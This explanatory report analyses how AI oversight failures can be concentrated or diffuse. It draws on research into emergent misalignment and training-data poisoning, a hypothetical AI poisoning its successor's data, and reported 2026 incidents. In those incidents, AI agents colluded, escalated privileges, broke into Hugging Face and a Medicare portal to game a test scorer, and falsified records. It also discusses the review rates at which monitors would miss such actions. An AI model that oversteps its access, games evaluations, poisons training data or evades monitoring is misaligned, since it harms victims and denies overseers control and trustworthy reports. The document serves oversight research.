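Training data can also change behaviour far outside its subject. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then behaved badly on prompts unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. It was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the data presented insecure code as educational.

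This last control matters to an overseer because the same insecure code had different effects depending on the surrounding text. A reviewer who checked only whether each program was secure could not tell which dataset would misalign a model.

The size of the original effect depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that in Betley and colleagues' experiments, models misbehaved in 20% of answers to eight selected questions but in only 6% of answers to 48 preregistered ones. Using 240 prompts, Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Larger models were generally more affected.

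The type of data also made a large difference. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned twelve models on reckless medical advice, all twelve gave worse answers on the same prompts. This is weaker evidence of a broad change, because some of the prompts concerned safety and harm, which bad medical advice involves. Seven of the twelve also became less truthful, which is harder to explain by overlap with the training data.

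In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to between 26.8% and 34.5% of prompts outside those fields. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether changing a model's earlier training protects it from this. All four of its models became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including one whose earlier training had added text about well-behaved AI.

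Misalignment often appears late in training. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each model on 5,400 code examples in about 40 steps and tested it along the way. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest open model, showed no significant misalignment after eight steps, or about 1,000 examples, although it had already learned at least 93% of the coding task. It became clearly misaligned after training on more examples of the same kind. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of task performance.

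### The stakes of a single document

These results are hard to fit to a criterion based on the stakes of each action, because one poisoned document may do nothing by itself. Suppose an AI writes poisoned documents one at a time. A company's next model will learn a harmful response from 250 of them but not from 249, and the company will lose $10 million if the model learns it.

The marginal stakes of a document are the loss it adds to what earlier documents have caused. The average stakes are the total loss divided by the number of documents.

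| Document | Marginal stakes | Average stakes over 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 249th | $0 | $40,000 |
| 250th | $10 million | $40,000 |
| 251st and later | $0 | Not included |

Neither figure describes the harm from a single document well. The marginal figure assigns the whole loss to the 250th document, although it may be identical to the other 249. The average figure assigns moderate harm to each document, although an AI that wrote only one would do no harm.

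Judging each document by what its removal would prevent causes a different difficulty. If the AI had planted 500, removing any one would change nothing, so each would seem harmless. The developer would have to remove 251 to avoid the loss.

Christiano's ρ is a maximum that must hold even in situations the AI has created, so the 250th document makes ρ $10 million. But his definition also assumes that the AI is aligned at every later step. If an aligned AI would tell the developer about the earlier documents in time to delete them, even the 250th document costs almost nothing while training is still months away. In that case, the stakes rise when training begins rather than when the count reaches 250.

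Nobody knows the exact threshold either. Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments show only that 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough. If the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 101 to 250, each document in that range has a 1 in 150 chance of being the one that reaches it, and so adds about $67,000 to the expected loss. This uncertainty reduces the largest marginal stakes from $10 million to about $67,000, but the 250 documents together are no safer.

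There may be no sharp threshold at all. For one fine-tuning experiment, in which a trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests, Souly and colleagues fitted the curve

success rate = 0.86 × N^(−0.86ᵇ),

where N is the size of the dataset and b is the number of poisoned examples. The table applies it to a dataset of 10,000 examples.

| Poisoned examples | Success rate on the curve | Average gain per added example |
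|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 1.1 points |
| 20 | 55% | 4.4 points |
| 30 | 78% | 2.3 points |
| 40 | 84% | 0.6 points |
| 50 | 86% | 0.1 points |

On this curve, every poisoned example raises the success rate, but those between the 10th and the 20th raise it about thirty times as much as those between the 40th and the 50th. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the number of poisoned examples needed for a 50% success rate only from about 17 to about 20. Souly and colleagues warn that other curves could fit the data equally well, so the exact gains deserve little weight.

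The damage the AI can do before anyone corrects it is again a better measure. If the AI can write 250 documents before the developer checks any of them, and the developer then trains on them all, that damage is $10 million, no matter which document we attribute it to.

### Finding the documents and undoing the harm

At a 2% review rate, reviewers have a 99.4% chance of reading at least one of 250 poisoned documents. A rate of 1.2% is enough for a 95% chance.

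However, reading 1.2% of a model's training data takes a lot of work. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest model in Souly and colleagues' study trained on about 260 million of them, and reviewers would have to read 3.1 million. At a minute each, that would take one person about 26 years, compared with a little over a year for the smallest model. Both datasets contain the same number of poisoned documents, so the work of finding one grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

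Detection is much easier if the developer knows that the threat is one AI's output. If that AI wrote 10,000 documents, a 2% sample is only 200, which reviewers can read in a few hours. Their chance of finding at least one poisoned document is 99.4% if they recognise every one they read, and still about 71% if they recognise only a quarter.

Until training starts, the developer can easily undo the poisoning by deleting the planted documents. After training, how hard the behaviour is to remove depends on what people know about it. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5 Turbo models that had learned to answer in German after a trigger and trained them to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples reduced the trigger's success rate to below 30%. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, 2,000 examples reduced it almost to zero. Souly and colleagues knew which behaviour to correct, but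 a developer who doesn't know may have to rely on general training, which might not remove it.

Evidence is mixed on whether general training removes planted behaviour. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one of two companies in models, then trained them on ordinary instructions. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. This suggests that larger models recover better, but Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which planted behaviour was more likely to survive in larger models. That work added the behaviour after pretraining (the long first phase of training on general text), so the two findings may not conflict. Neither finding gives developers much reason to assume that routine training will remove a planted behaviour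 they have not found.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that an apparently quick cure for emergent misalignment depended largely on the length of the training answers. They misaligned a model with 14 billion parameters using risky financial advice, and about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to cure it. The model also resisted a second attempt to misalign it. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They used only one base model, but the result is a good reason to distrust cures that use so few examples until someone has repeated them with different data.

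Correcting the model once it is in use doesn't undo what it has already done, but an overseer can limit further harm by checking its outputs. Alber and colleagues compared their models' statements with a database of established medical relationships and caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Another score they reported implies that about one in five flagged answers was harmless. This kind of check works when there are reliable facts to compare against, which is much less often the case in safety research.

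### When an AI writes its successor's data

In all these experiments, people chose the harmful data, so the results show how models respond to it, but not whether an AI would plant such data or could make it effective without testing it first. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models to test the effects of 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, whereas an AI might have only one chance to affect its successor.

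An attack that needs only a small, fixed number of documents is alarming because an outsider can probably control only a tiny share of a model's training data. But an AI that writes much of its successor's training data could control a large share. For such an AI, Halder and colleagues' work on gradual damage may be more relevant than the 250-document result, although that work did not involve one model trying to influence another.

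The experiments also provide little evidence about whether a successor could hide what it had learned. A model that gives misaligned answers to a quarter of ordinary prompts would probably fail a basic test before release, but one that secretly served another AI's goals might pass. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* argues that such attacks could be truly catastrophic only with AI much more capable than today's. It suggests that testing a model's behaviour could probably still reveal a secret loyalty, but that this may change as models get better at hiding one.

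Researchers disagree about how to classify AIs covertly poisoning other AIs' training data. UK AISI's research agenda lists this threat separately from concentrated failures, which it describes as a relatively small number of actions that could lead to humans losing control. A commenter on Redwood Research's site thought a single batch of poisoned data might well be a high-stakes failure.

### One batch or 250 documents

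Both views are defensible because they use different units of action. If the unit is the batch, the AI takes one action that can cause the whole loss, so the failure is concentrated. The failure is diffuse if each document counts as a separate action, since the AI then takes 250 actions, most of which would do nothing alone. Reversibility and delay don't help in choosing the unit, because the developer has months to delete the data easily either way.

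| | One batch | 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes per action | $10 million | $40,000 on average |
| Harmful actions | One | 250 |
| Verdict | Concentrated | Diffuse |
| Advice to the overseer | Check the whole batch before training on it | Review a sample while the AI is writing |

Treating the batch as one action means the developer should not start training until someone has approved the data. The AI can keep working in the meantime. The check should cover what a model learns from the batch as well as what each document contains, for example by training a small test model on the whole batch.

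How well a test model works depends on the failure. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that a small model would learn a simple triggered response from about as many documents as a large one, but testers would have to try the right trigger to see it. A small model trained on insecure code could seem safe even if the real model would not be, because Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only in very large models. In that case, it is safer to test the real model repeatedly during training, which can reveal the misalignment before release.

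Treating each document as an action allows checks that take less work and start earlier. If one AI writes 10,000 documents and poisons 250 of them, reviewers who read 200 will probably see at least one poisoned document, possibly months before training. But they will probably see only about five, so the developer then has to find the other 245, which requires a record of which AI wrote which documents. Forethought suggests that defenders may be able to win only if they record all training data, and that companies may need to start building the systems for this well in advance.

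## Slow escalation of privileges in real incidents

Security engineers call it privilege escalation when a person or program gains access rights that nobody meant to grant. An agent managing a company's servers might find a password that lets it read more files, learn from those files how to change settings, and continue until it can delete the company's only backups. Each new permission takes effect at once because it changes what the agent's next action can do, whereas a poisoned document has no effect until a developer trains a model on it.

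An administrator could revoke any of these privileges within minutes, and gaining them doesn't directly harm the company. But the last one makes it possible to ruin the company with a single command. The failure looks diffuse if we count every action that led to the loss, but concentrated if we count only the command that caused it.

### Stakes that grow with access

The stakes of the server agent's actions, Christiano's ρ, depend on its permissions. Suppose one command can cost the company at most $10 at first, and this limit quadruples each time the agent gains more access. After five such gains, one command can cost up to $10,240. After ten, it can cost about $10.5 million, enough to ruin the company.

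Strictly speaking, ρ is $10.5 million from the first day, because it covers any access the agent could gain. But that figure doesn't help an overseer decide what to check this week, when no command can cost more than $10.

The privilege gains look harmless under Christiano's definition, because an agent that was aligned from then on would report any powerful password it found. Nearly all the loss comes from the final command, and by then it is too late to start monitoring the agent.

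A situation can go from low-stakes to high-stakes without any change in the agent's motives, so it is more useful to estimate the stakes at the level of access the agent could reach before anyone corrects it. If the agent needs 20 commands for each gain in access and the retraining delay is 100 commands, it can make five gains before retraining corrects it, so the overseer should plan for commands that cost $10,240.

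### Ten chances to notice

Gradual escalation gives the overseer more chances to notice a problem than a single ruinous command does. If the overseer has a 5% chance of noticing each of ten gains in privilege, the chance of noticing at least one before the ruinous command is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. To raise that to 95%, the overseer would need a 26% chance of noticing each gain.

The overseer also needs time to act. A two-day review of any privilege gain ends before the ruinous command if the gains come a week apart, but always ends too late if they come an hour apart, because the agent then finishes within half a day.

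The 40% is also too high if the overseer only cancels the agent's new permissions and lets it continue. The agent can then try again, with a 60% chance of going unnoticed each time. Over three attempts, its chance of going unnoticed at least once is about 94%.

An overseer can do much better by concentrating on the later gains. The table applies the earlier cost-based review rule, 1 − 0.05^(x/100,000), where x is how much each gain adds to the most one command can cost.

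| Gain | Most one command can then cost | Chance that the overseer reviews this gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4th | $2,560 | 6% |
| 5th | $10,240 | 21% |
| 6th | $40,960 | 60% |
| 7th | $163,840 | 97% |
| 10th | $10.5 million | Nearly 100% |

The overseer now has a 99% chance of reviewing at least one of the first seven gains, compared with 30% at a flat rate of 5%. But the rule works only if the overseer knows what each new permission makes possible. In the largest incident so far, the agents exploited software weaknesses that the software's makers did not know about.

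### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but let them use an internal server that supplied software packages. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the agents' misuse of that server back to April.

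| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote their first known file to the package server | No known response |
| 12 May | Left the first message for other agents there | No known response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | An internal team saw messages and forbidden internet access at around this time |
| 26 June | Gained administrator access to the server | Investigated an alert the next day but let the test continue |
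| 4 July | Overloaded the server | Took it offline on 5 July and rebuilt it |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No known response |
| 10 July | Found and shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials | No known response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | No known response |
| 19 July | Took control of parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure | Investigated an alert and began stopping the tests |
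| 20 July | | Recognised its agents' likely role in the attack |

The best outside evidence comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

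Their agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all their data came from the last week. They did not examine the events of May or the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, so the only evidence about those comes from OpenAI.

The agents passed access to one another. For example, one agent posted the 14 credentials it had found, and others could then use them. An overseer who followed one agent at a time might have seen that agent use a password without seeing how anyone had obtained it.

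Accounts of the agents' motive differ. Hugging Face believed they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI also describes them as looking for answers online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept their cheating. This last account seems better supported, because the investigators could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer a motive from what the agents did. The motive does not change the number of actions or the damage.

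### What OpenAI noticed in time

In the ten-step example, noticing one gain in privileges is enough to prevent the loss. But OpenAI had signs of trouble at least three times before the attack, on or around 26 May, 27 June and 5 July. On 27 June, its responders traced an alert to ExploitGym agents that were exchanging messages and using the package server to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

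The responders looked in time but failed to recognize what they were seeing. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It adds that on 5 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages.

OpenAI responded much more strongly on 5 and 6 July. It cancelled the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server and blocked the weakness that had given them administrator access. It restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents found another way to regain the access they had lost, and they reached a public website just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server had gone online.

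Rebuilding the server also could not remove what the research model had learned. Its developers had trained it during the weeks when agents could use the first message board and reach the internet. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the model and found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during the run. Some had received rewards for tasks they completed this way.

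The agents' early gains of access were minor mistakes of the kind Christiano expected training to correct, and OpenAI had weeks to correct them. But the training signal rewarded results and took too little account of how the agents achieved them, so more training made such gains of access more common.

OpenAI says that the automatic reviewer in Codex, its coding product, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. A monitor with even a 50% chance of flagging each of ten gains in privilege, independently of the others, would miss all ten about one time in a thousand. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary, and they concern an attack it had already studied. A flag alone would also not have been enough, since people investigated the alert of 27 June and let the agents continue.

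Task type could have been a better guide to where to look. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents apparently searched for ways to cheat when they could not succeed honestly. An overseer who watched only the agents on those tasks would have had 78% fewer tasks to cover and missed little.

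### Two months or thirteen hours

The time the overseer had depends on which action counts as the start. The table gives the time from three possible starting points to early on 12 July, when the agents had high-level access to several groups of Hugging Face servers.

| Starting point | Time until the agents had this access | Time until OpenAI recognised its agents' role |
|---|---|---|
| First message between agents, 12 May | 61 days | 69 days |
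| Administrator access to the package server, 26 June | 16 days | 24 days |
| First command on a Hugging Face server, 11 July | Less than 13 hours | 9 days |

OpenAI was about eight days late in every row, so judged by time, the failure counts as concentrated from any of these starting points. But the starting point affects what could have prevented the failure. A slow investigation of the first warning would have been enough if OpenAI had two months, but with only thirteen hours it would have needed a monitor that could recognise the attack and stop the agents almost immediately.

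The stakes also rose unevenly. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that at 22:43 on 11 July a single stolen credential gave the agents administrator access to several groups of servers. Someone at Hugging Face had mistakenly given that credential too many rights years earlier. OpenAI describes the result more narrowly, as administrator-level access to one group and control of a machine in another. On either account, an overseer who expected each gain to quadruple the stakes would have badly underestimated this one.

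The delay at Hugging Face was different. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools raised signals during the attack, but nobody put them together at the time. Hugging Face cut the agents' network access on 13 July, after roughly two and a half days. Activity had already fallen sharply by then, partly because many of the agents' runs had ended on their own, so the test's time limits helped limit the damage.

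OpenAI learned of its role in the attack partly from the victim, Hugging Face. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Three days later, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI had found among its agents' files. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights Hugging Face's reply that it had already revoked the credentials in response to the attack.

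Even when an overseer recognises harm at once, agents can do a great deal more damage before they are stopped. OpenAI's decisive alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, but responders only began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of one of the machines running the package server.

### Seventeen thousand actions

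Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, mentions more than 17,000 recorded events. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later and fuller timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups. The actions run from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, an average of about one every 22 seconds. According to Noze's daily totals, 44% of them fell on 11 July.

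The total depends on the unit counted. Hugging Face recovered its 17,600 actions from logs on an outside system that the agents had used, so there were probably more. Wijk and colleagues counted 70,000 messages and files, which took up about 1.2 million entries on the message board because agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. That is about 190 times the smallest count, the 6,280 groups. All of these counts are large enough to make the attack diffuse by number of actions, so the choice of unit matters much less here than for a batch of poisoned data.

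A random 2% sample would have contained about 352 of the 17,600 actions. If 700 agents had shared the actions equally, each would have taken about 25, and the sample would have included actions from only about 40% of the agents. Light sampling would therefore have found the attack easily, but reviewers would have needed to follow the links between agents to stop every one.

### What people could repair

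Hugging Face closed the weaknesses the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test, but had not tampered with public models or published software.

OpenAI disabled 311 package repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July. It eventually removed the package server from its research environment.

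People could therefore repair most of the harm, though with considerable effort. They could not undo the copying of private data, including four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. That loss seems modest, but the same access let the agents propose changes to Hugging Face's source code, and on 13 July they opened a draft change, which nobody merged. A harmful change to software that many other organisations download could have done far more damage in one step than everything before it.

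### The Medicare portal

Another of OpenAI's agents entered an Australian government website three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) places the incident between about 4 and 5 am, Australian Eastern time, on 19 June. While researching medical spending, the agent failed to get non-public data from a health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

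The escalation took about an hour and the discovery took months.

| Event | Days after the access |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team has a record of the incident (12 August) | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare (10 September) | 83 |
| The agency reads the email (11 September) | 84 |
| The agency confirms the weakness (15 September) | 88 |

The Australian government's own systems never raised an alarm. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese asked investigators to find out why. OpenAI found the incident only when it reviewed billions of past runs.

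The number of actions the OpenAI agent took on the Australian Medicare portal is unknown. Martin (2026) reported on 25 September, in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, that neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs. He also reported that archived code from the portal directed visitors to an address that needed no password, so the agent may have only followed the site's own directions.

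Documents the government released in November make this innocent reading less likely. OpenAI wrote in its email to the agency that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions. The model read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. This goes well beyond opening a public page, even if the portal needed no password.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, deleted data or kept its access. Albanese later described the incident as minor, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. An agent that can run instructions on a server may be able to do more than this one did, but without the logs we cannot say how much harm a single further action could have done.

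Time is the clearest criterion here. The agent had finished using its access weeks before anyone could have intervened. Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review in November, including compulsory reporting of such incidents. Faster reporting would help other victims and speed up repairs, but it would not have stopped this agent, whose developer took 54 days to find out what it had done.

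### A human comparison

People have escalated their access far more slowly. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to XZ Utils, a free compression tool included in most Linux systems. Over the next two years, Jia Tan made hundreds of mostly useful changes, and the tool's volunteer maintainer gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, including the right to publish new versions. In February 2024, Jia Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor that could have given the attacker control of a large number of servers.

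Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor about five weeks later while investigating why logins had become half a second slower. He reported it on 29 March 2024. The affected versions had reached mainly test releases of Linux, and their maintainers went back to an earlier version.

The ten-step formula would have offered little reassurance in the Jia Tan case. Jia Tan received each new right from someone entitled to grant it, so reviewers had almost nothing to detect in the individual gains, whereas OpenAI's agents broke rules to gain access and set off alarms. Reviewers had more than two years to notice Jia Tan, but that time helped little without a visible sign that anything was wrong.

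### The incidents by all four criteria

None of these incidents did catastrophic harm. The table therefore considers both what happened and what the access would have allowed.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | XZ Utils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes per action | Low in May, high by 12 July | Unknown, although the actual harm was minor | Low until the release of the backdoor, then very high |
| Number of actions | About 17,600 in the recovered logs | Unknown, within about an hour | Hundreds over more than two years |
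| Can people undo the harm? | Mostly, except for the copying of private data | Mostly, except for the reading of private files | Yes, because someone found it early |
| Time to intervene | Weeks before the attack, hours once it was under way | Less than the overseer needed | Years before the release and weeks after it |

The attack on Hugging Face and the XZ backdoor were diffuse while the attackers were gaining access, and could have become concentrated once they had enough of it. An overseer can therefore review early gains in access after they happen, provided that someone acts on the findings, but has to block any gain that would allow a ruinous action.

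Reversibility would have been a poor guide to the right moment. OpenAI could still cancel the agents' permissions on 5 July, and did, but that didn't show how soon they would be back. The XZ backdoor was easy to remove in March 2024 but would have been much harder a year later, after it had spread to servers around the world.

### What case reports can and cannot support

Evidence beyond these few cases is thin. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers 44 incidents in which AI agents misbehaved. About 25 involved deception, and in five of those the agents' actions could have fooled users even on closer review. If the same proportions held for incidents of escalating access, roughly one in nine could fool users in this way. However, the report collects known incidents, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave or how many incidents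 have gone unnoticed.

One figure in the same report is closer to a rate. At least 16% of successful runs on tasks that take eight hours or more involved cheating. Cheating on a test is much less serious than taking over a server, but the attack on Hugging Face began with agents that were trying to cheat.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from the companies involved. OpenAI could remove non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' account, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment and spent six days at the company. They had no access to the main research model, and their investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

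They also had roughly 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long and too much to read in full, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although that model had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 96 transcripts contained records that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases they found were small tests, but more careful falsification would have been harder to find. The counts of agents and messages are therefore estimates, though only an enormous error would mean that there were a handful of attackers rather than 700.

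Selection in which incidents become public probably distorts the evidence more. We know about the Medicare incident because OpenAI searched its old records, and a developer that never searched would have had nothing to report. The attack on Hugging Face involved thousands of actions against a company that was monitoring its systems. Quiet escalation by a single agent, against a victim with weaker monitoring, is much less likely to become public.

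None of these cases was a catastrophe, either. One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. It is strong evidence that agents can build up dangerous access from small gains while their developer overlooks the warnings. It is much weaker evidence about what they would do with that access, since these agents were trying to get a better test score and had little reason to destroy anything. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

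## How regulators, engineers and risk researchers grade failures

After an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, an AI developer may have only days to decide whether it must tell a regulator. Regulators therefore need criteria that developers can apply before they know all the facts, even if researchers still disagree about which property matters most.

The EU has such criteria in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, and developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on severe risks, applies only to the most advanced models. It was written on the assumption that it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

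An appendix lists six "contributing characteristics" that help developers identify systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Three of these characteristics resemble criteria for concentrated failures.

- High velocity means that harm can happen fast enough to outpace the measures against it. Like the comparison h < d + c, this measures speed relative to the response.
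- A risk is difficult or impossible to reverse if repair would take extraordinary effort, resources or time, or if no repair is possible.
- Asymmetric impact means that a small number of actors or events can do disproportionate harm.

The list separates these characteristics, so a risk can have one without the others. For example, catastrophically insecure code that rarely runs has an asymmetric and perhaps irreversible impact, but it leaves plenty of time to fix it.

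The phrase "actors or events" again leaves it unclear what to count. A model that slightly degrades thousands of pieces of research is one actor but causes thousands of events, so its impact is asymmetric if we count actors and diffuse if we count events.

The other three characteristics are that a risk grows with a model's capabilities, that it grows with the model's reach, and that it can set off further risks. All three can apply to harm that builds up slowly across millions of users, so the list favours concentrated failures less than it first appears to.

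### Two days for a power station, ten for a death

The Code is stricter about which failures developers must report first. The table compares its deadlines for an initial report with those for high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment or credit-scoring tools. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains the deadlines for high-risk systems.

| What happened | General-purpose models (Code) | High-risk systems (AI Act) |
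|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious incident that is also a widespread infringement of EU law | No separate deadline | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

The shorter deadlines are most likely meant for failures that could soon spread and get much worse, which is close to the criterion of time. Stolen passwords, for example, can expose other organisations within hours, and a quick report lets authorities warn them. Severity and reversibility don't explain the order, because a death, which can't be undone, has a longer deadline than a breach that hurts nobody.

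The word "irreversible" fits this purpose badly. If an AI system causes a power cut that engineers could end within a week, the disruption is reversible, so the two-day deadline does not apply. Yet early help from the authorities could do the most good in cases like this. The draft guidance reduces the problem by advising companies to send an initial report if they don't yet know whether the disruption is irreversible.

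That guidance explicitly excludes general-purpose models, but it interprets the same phrase as the Code uses. A disruption can count as irreversible if it destroys specialised equipment that is not readily available, or disables a power substation that would take years to replace. People can rebuild a substation, so "irreversible" here means that repair would take too long or cost too much. Losing essential records that nobody can reliably restore also counts. The loss of PocketOS's records would not, even if the company had been critical infrastructure, because its cloud provider restored them.

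The two-day deadline for widespread infringements shows that European law can treat diffuse failures as urgent, as well as concentrated ones. An infringement is widespread if, for example, it harms the collective interests of people in at least three member states at the same time. A recruitment tool that rejects women in several countries could qualify through thousands of separate decisions, even if no single decision caused large-scale harm.

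### When the clock starts

All of the Code's deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, so they don't limit how long the developer can take to notice. OpenAI recognised its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have ended on 25 July, twelve days after the attack ended.

OpenAI disclosed the attack to the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Bastians and Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026) argues that the law required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases.

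Slow harm is harder to report under a system built around incidents. A report under the Code has to give the incident's start and end dates, or the best approximation, and the chain of events that led to it. A developer could supply these for a break-in but would struggle to do so for a model that made its users slightly worse informed over three years. Developers should also report patterns revealed by monitoring, including data on near misses, but they can leave these out of the initial report.

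In 2026, enforcement and monitoring changed more than the criteria did. The AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

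The change most relevant to diffuse failures came from a July meeting between the AI Office and companies that had signed the Code. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office described how data on the use of a released model could help assess its risks. Tests before release can reveal a model's dangerous abilities, but harm that takes thousands of ordinary interactions to emerge may show up only in usage data.

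### Why engineers stopped multiplying

Engineers have long graded failures using failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team lists the ways a product or process could fail and rates each one from 1 to 10 on three scales. Severity is how bad the effect would be, occurrence is how often the cause is likely to arise, and detection is how likely the existing checks are to miss the failure.

The traditional method multiplies the three ratings to give a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and the team addresses the failures with the highest numbers first. The next table shows two hypothetical car failures.

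| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes fail | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| The radio cuts out | 3 | 4 | 5 | 60 |

The two failures have the same priority, although one can kill people and the other is a nuisance. Part of the problem is that the ratings are only ranks, so a severity of 10 means worse than a severity of 5, but not twice as bad.

Suppose each step on every scale means a tenfold increase in the loss, the frequency or the chance that the checks miss the failure. The brake failure is then seven steps worse in severity, two steps rarer and two steps easier to catch. Its expected loss is 10³, or 1,000, times that of the radio failure, even though the products are equal. On such scales the team should add the ratings, which gives 15 for the brakes and 12 for the radio.

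In 2019 two car industry bodies, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in the United States and the VDA in Germany, dropped the product of the severity, occurrence and detection ratings from their joint handbook. They objected that it weights the three ratings equally and so hides large differences in risk. They replaced it with tables that assign a high, medium or low priority to each combination of ratings. Severity has the most weight, followed by occurrence and then detection. A severe failure can still have a low priority if it is rare and the checks are good enough.

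A single score for how concentrated an AI failure is would have the same problem. If an overseer multiplied ratings for stakes, speed and reversibility, a fast, reversible failure could get the same score as a slow, irreversible one, although the two call for different oversight.

Priority tables make the problem of units worse. Suppose a team rates degraded research one experiment at a time. A slightly poor experiment has a severity of 1, but such experiments are constant and the checks nearly always miss them, so the product of the three ratings is 1 × 10 × 10 = 100. If the team rates the year's research as a whole, the severity might be 9 and the product 900. In a priority table, the single experiment gets a low priority however often it occurs, because it has the lowest severity. A team that uses these tables needs to rate the accumulated effect as well as the individual fault.

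### Grades for loss of control

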